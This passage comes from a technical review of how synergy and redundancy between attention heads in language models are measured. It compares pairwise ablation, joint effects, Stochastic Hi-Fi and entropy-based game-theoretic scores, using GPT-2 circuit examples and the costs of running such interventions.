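Five runs per group would be too few. An 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of $g = 0.7$, half the advantage over random heads, would require about 17 runs per group, with A and C together compared against B and D. Finding no difference would also mean little unless the synergy ranking within each layer stayed similar on a new set of prompts.

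No one appears to have published a replication of the original experiment. A useful replication would include a Llama or OLMo model, since uninformative rewards rarely help those models, and would add problems written after the model's training data was collected. It could also measure whether pairs of trained heads gain synergy about the correct answer. If accuracy rises without this gain, the heads may be good ones to train, but not because training makes them combine more information.

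## Measuring synergy by intervening on combinations of heads

Experiments that disable or train a quarter or half of a model's heads at once cannot show whether any two of those heads work together. A direct test is to disable each head in a pair alone, then both together, and check whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect. Any difference measures the pair's interventional synergy, which can differ from the synergy measured in their recorded activity.

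### Behaviour and mechanism

*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-order mechanism as a rule that involves three or more parts at once, and shows that synergy can occur without one.

Their example is a set of three magnetic spins, each up or down, where each pair has lower energy when its spins differ. The three pairs cannot all differ at once, so near absolute zero the system is in one of six equally likely states, each with two spins alike and one opposite. Any two spins match a third of the time, so one carries 0.082 bits about another. Two spins together carry 0.333 bits about the third, because they determine it when they match, and it is equally likely to be up or down when they differ. The co-information is $0.082 + 0.082 - 0.333 = -0.17$ bits, so every nonnegative measure gives at least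 0.17 bits of synergy, even though the energy contains only pairwise terms.

Parts that do not interact can also have synergy. Pérez-Reche describes a theorem about variables that share a fluctuating Gaussian environment. The environment produces only redundancy if the variables' response to it stays constant, but it can produce synergy if their response changes over time. Attention heads respond differently to different tokens, so the text they share could be such an environment.

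Recorded synergy is still some evidence about mechanisms. In *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024) simulated magnetic spins and a spreading infection, with 200 units in each system. As the three-way mechanism grew stronger, triples that had it became more synergistic than triples linked only in pairs. But all the triples showed some synergy, and the difference was clear only for certain interaction strengths. In the magnetic system, the difference disappeared once the pairwise coupling was strong enough to align the spins.

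### Four runs of the model

To measure a joint effect, a researcher runs the model on the same prompts with neither head, with each head alone, and with both. Let $L_0$, $L_A$, $L_B$ and $L_{AB}$ be the loss (prediction error) in these four runs. The joint effect is the improvement from both heads minus the improvements from each alone:

$$J = (L_0 - L_{AB}) - (L_0 - L_A) - (L_0 - L_B) = L_A + L_B - L_0 - L_{AB}.$$

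| Pair | Neither head | A alone | B alone | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Backup | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Independent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The cooperating heads help only together. In the backup pair, either head is enough.

Disabling one head at a time in the intact model misses both kinds of interaction. In the backup pair, the loss stays at 1 whichever head is disabled, so both heads look useless. In the cooperating pair, the loss rises to 2, as it does in the independent pair, so distinguishing these two pairs requires disabling both heads. Starting with both heads disabled and restoring one at a time shows that the backup heads are useful but makes the cooperating heads look useless.

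Like co-information, the joint effect can be zero because cooperation and duplication cancel.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10 percent with neither head, 20 percent with either one alone and 40 percent with both. The joint effect on the probability is +10 percentage points. If the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, each head lowers the loss by 1 bit, and the joint effect is zero.

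### Interactions in real circuits

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared removing and restoring heads in several language models. To remove a head's contribution, they ran the model on the original prompt but gave the head its activity from an altered prompt. To restore it, they did the reverse. The difference between the two results measures how the head interacts with the rest of the model.

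Removal and restoration ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) when the altered prompt changed only one word, in a test of whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. On the indirect-object task, where the model must complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, removal gave low scores to the backup heads. Restoration gave scores near zero to heads that help detect the repeated name, because these heads matter only when later heads are also active.

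The effects of disabling larger groups of heads do not add up either. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the repeated one. Disabling all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered it by 3.68, while disabling only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

Other studies have also found such interactions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) identified three heads that can substitute for one another in a circuit for sycophancy. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found non-negligible joint effects between an attention head and a feed-forward block in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

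In four models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* disabled the five strongest induction heads, then the rest of their community, then the whole community. The damage from the first two tests added up to much more than the damage from the third. This result resembles the cooperating pair, not the backup pair. The paper describes it as overlap between the parts, which could easily be misread as meaning that they hold copies of the same information.

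### Stochastic Hi-Fi

A joint effect also depends on which other heads are active. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stochastic Hi-Fi, which deals with this by measuring each component in many contexts. The method adapts the Hi-Fi measure to interventions on a trained model.

Let $L(C)$ be the loss when only the components in the set $C$ keep their real activity and replacement values stand in for the others. Adding component $i$ to that context reduces the loss by

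$$g_i(C) = L(C) - L(C\cup\{i\}).$$

The method then defines three contributions:

$$U_i = \min_C g_i(C), \qquad R_i = g_i(\emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\emptyset).$$

The unique contribution, $U_i$, is the component's smallest gain in any context. The redundant contribution, $R_i$, is how far its gain can fall below its gain alone, and the synergistic contribution, $S_i$, is how far its gain can rise above that. A head in the cooperating pair has $(U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1)$, and one in the backup pair has $(0, 1, 0)$.

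#### Why one signed score is not enough

Many existing methods give each pair of inputs a single score, and researchers read a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues prove that such scores fail for a model that computes the parity of three independent fair bits, when a random bit replaces any missing input.

If any input is missing, the output is wrong half the time, and the average squared error is 1/2. With all three inputs, the error is zero. Adding an input therefore reduces the error only when the other two are present, in which case it reduces it by 1/2, so each input has $(U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1/2)$.

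Some pair scores, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, count only effects that arise within the pair. They are zero for all three pairs, so they do not show the synergy. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs. Each pair then scores +1/4 when the output is 1 and −1/4 when the output is 0, although the inputs combine in the same way in both cases.

The sign changes partly because these indices decompose the model's output, whereas Stochastic Hi-Fi decomposes its error. The Shapley interaction index would give +1/4 every time if it were applied to the reduction in error, but it would still present a three-way effect as three pairwise ones. Aghilar and colleagues note that their theorem covers this example and is not a universal impossibility result.

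#### Ten heads in GPT-2

They also tested the method on ten heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Three were name movers, which copy a name to the output. Four were S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The other three were an induction head, a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head, which help detect the repetition. The team measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of active and disabled heads, using 30 prompts in each of five runs. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output over a set of altered sentences.

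For a pair of heads, synergy is defined as the largest positive joint effect in any context, and redundancy as the largest negative one. The strongest synergy was between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383 over four pairs, with almost no redundancy (0.003). This fits the circuit, because the S-inhibition heads use the signal that the induction head helps provide. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, was between the induction head and the duplicate-token head, which detect the repeated name in two different ways.

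The exact figures are less certain. An appendix lists 0.193 as the highest net synergy of any pair, which is impossible if four pairs average 0.38. The paper also describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but average synergy exceeds average redundancy for name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). The main result still appeared in a larger analysis of all 26 heads, where induction and S-inhibition heads again had high synergy (0.475 over 16 pairs).

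Three heads had almost no positive effect alone but substantial synergy with others:

| Head | Role | Effect when restored alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 0 | Name mover | −0.235 | 1.018 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | −0.052 | 0.586 |
| Layer 4, head 11 | Previous token | −0.020 | 0.461 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe these heads as nearly invisible to single interventions. This holds for their intervention, which restores one head while the other nine stay disabled, because a name mover lacks most of the input it needs when the S-inhibition heads are off. Intervening on one head in an otherwise intact model can easily reveal name movers, which is how Wang and colleagues originally found them.

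The redundant contribution can include interference as well as duplication. Restoring another name mover (layer 9, head 6) alone improves the logit difference by 0.153, but restoring it in the worst context reduces the logit difference by 1.214. The method therefore assigns the head 1.368 units of redundancy. A duplicate could reduce the head's gain to zero but not below, so most of this redundancy is interference.

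Because the pair scores use extremes, two heads that interact strongly in only one of 256 contexts score as highly as two that do so in all of them. Analyses with more heads also have more contexts, which can raise the maximum but not lower it, so scores from analyses with different numbers of heads are hard to compare.

### A game-theoretic score without intervention

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats heads as players in a game and calculates the Harsanyi dividend of a group of heads, which is the part of the group's value that its smaller subgroups do not account for. A group's value is the joint entropy of its heads' outputs, with each output simplified to the positions that receive the most attention. Bouchaffra recorded head outputs from BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 GSM8K problems and compared heads within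 the same layer.

With this choice of value, a pair's dividend is the mutual information between the two heads, so it cannot be negative. A triple's dividend is the interaction information, which is positive for net synergy and negative for net redundancy. Every triple's dividend was negative, so Bouchaffra concludes that the heads are redundant in groups of three.

The small sample can explain this result. Nearly all the pairs in BERT's first layer scored 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest possible score with 500 examples. Pairs get this score whenever each head's output differs from example to example, even if the heads are unrelated. In the same situation, every triple gets a negative score equal in size to the entropy of its least varied head. Bouchaffra's GPT-2 example also fits this explanation. The triple scored −5.403, and it includes a head with unusually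 low entropy whose pair scores were about 5.4.

Only the pruning experiment intervened on the model. It scored each head by adding the head's own entropy to half its pair dividends, then removed the lowest-scoring heads. Removing 20 percent of GPT-2's heads this way raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. When fewer heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. The score contains no triples and increases with shared information, so its success is not evidence about synergy. In TinyLlama, the same score was highest in layers 8 to 16 of 22, which shows that a score that doesn't measure synergy can also peak in the middle layers.

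### What replaces a disabled head

Measuring a joint effect involves comparing a head's real output with a substitute, so the choice of substitute can change the result. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) shows this with an OR gate, whose output is 1 if either input is 1. Jansma measures how much someone can change the average output by setting one input or both. If the inputs are normally 1 with probability $p$, the redundant part of this causal power is $1-p$ and the synergistic part is $p$, so the split changes with $p$ even though the gate stays the same. When $p$ is 0.1, either input can usually switch the output by itself because the other is usually 0, and the causal power is 90 percent redundant. When $p$ is 0.9, changing the output usually requires setting both inputs to 0, and the causal power is 90 percent synergistic.

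Intervening still requires choosing a redundancy measure. Jansma defines shared power as the smaller of the two inputs' powers, which resembles MMI. If the output is the sum of two binary inputs, each input can change it by 1, and both together can change it by 2. The method then gives one unit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the joint effect $J$ is zero.

For language models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that interactions tend to grow as the substitute moves further from the original activity. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the rankings from removal and restoration had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. Their argument also applies to two heads in the same layer. If disabling them changes their contributions to the residual stream by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, then

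$$|J| \le \lVert\delta_A\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the loss between the four runs. Pairs with large outputs can therefore have large joint effects for reasons unrelated to the information they carry. Aghilar and colleagues tested different substitutes on small artificial datasets, where redundancy and synergy each shifted by about 0.1 on average, but they do not report such a test for attention heads.

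### Cost and scale

Calculating persistent synergy requires only recordings of the model's normal activity. Interventions require a new run over the prompts for every combination of heads:

| Test on GPT-2 small's 144 heads | Runs over the prompts |
|---|---|
| Disable each head | 145 |
| Disable each head and each pair | 10,441 |
| Disable every possible combination | $2.2\times10^{43}$ |

Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten heads on five sets of prompts took about 21 minutes on a single CPU. At that speed, testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take about 45 minutes for one set of prompts. Testing every combination of the circuit's 26 heads would take about six months, so the 26-head analysis almost certainly used a sample of combinations. Testing every pair among Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads would require 524,801 runs of a much larger model.

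Testing pairs in the intact model also misses groups of three or more heads that back each other up. Sampling other contexts, as Stochastic Hi-Fi does, can find such groups, but rare ones are easy to miss.

### Testing the synergistic core directly

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether heads with high persistent synergy also interact under intervention. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on whole sets of heads but did not do the separate runs needed to calculate a joint effect.

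The missing test could work as follows:

1. Calculate persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads on a fixed set of texts.
2. Choose 500 pairs with high synergy and 500 with low synergy. Match them on layer, output length, how slowly their activity changes, and the effect of disabling each head alone.
3. Measure the joint effect of each pair on the loss for the correct next token, using the same texts and substitutes in all four runs.
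4. Repeat the measurements with a different substitute and with some other heads disabled.

In GPT-2 small, step 3 would take at most 1,145 runs, about as many as the ten-head experiment needed for each set of prompts. If persistent synergy detects cooperation, the high-synergy pairs should have more positive joint effects than the matched pairs. Pairs with high persistent redundancy should have more negative joint effects, as backup heads do. If joint effects are unrelated to the scores, the scores do not show that the model combines the information the heads carry.

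The ten GPT-2 heads would make a good pilot because their joint effects are already known. The induction head should have high persistent synergy with the S-inhibition heads and high persistent redundancy with the duplicate-token head. But the indirect-object task requires only one output token, and measuring persistent synergy requires a series. Researchers would have to record the heads over longer texts that repeatedly require the model to choose between names, then measure the joint effects on the same texts.
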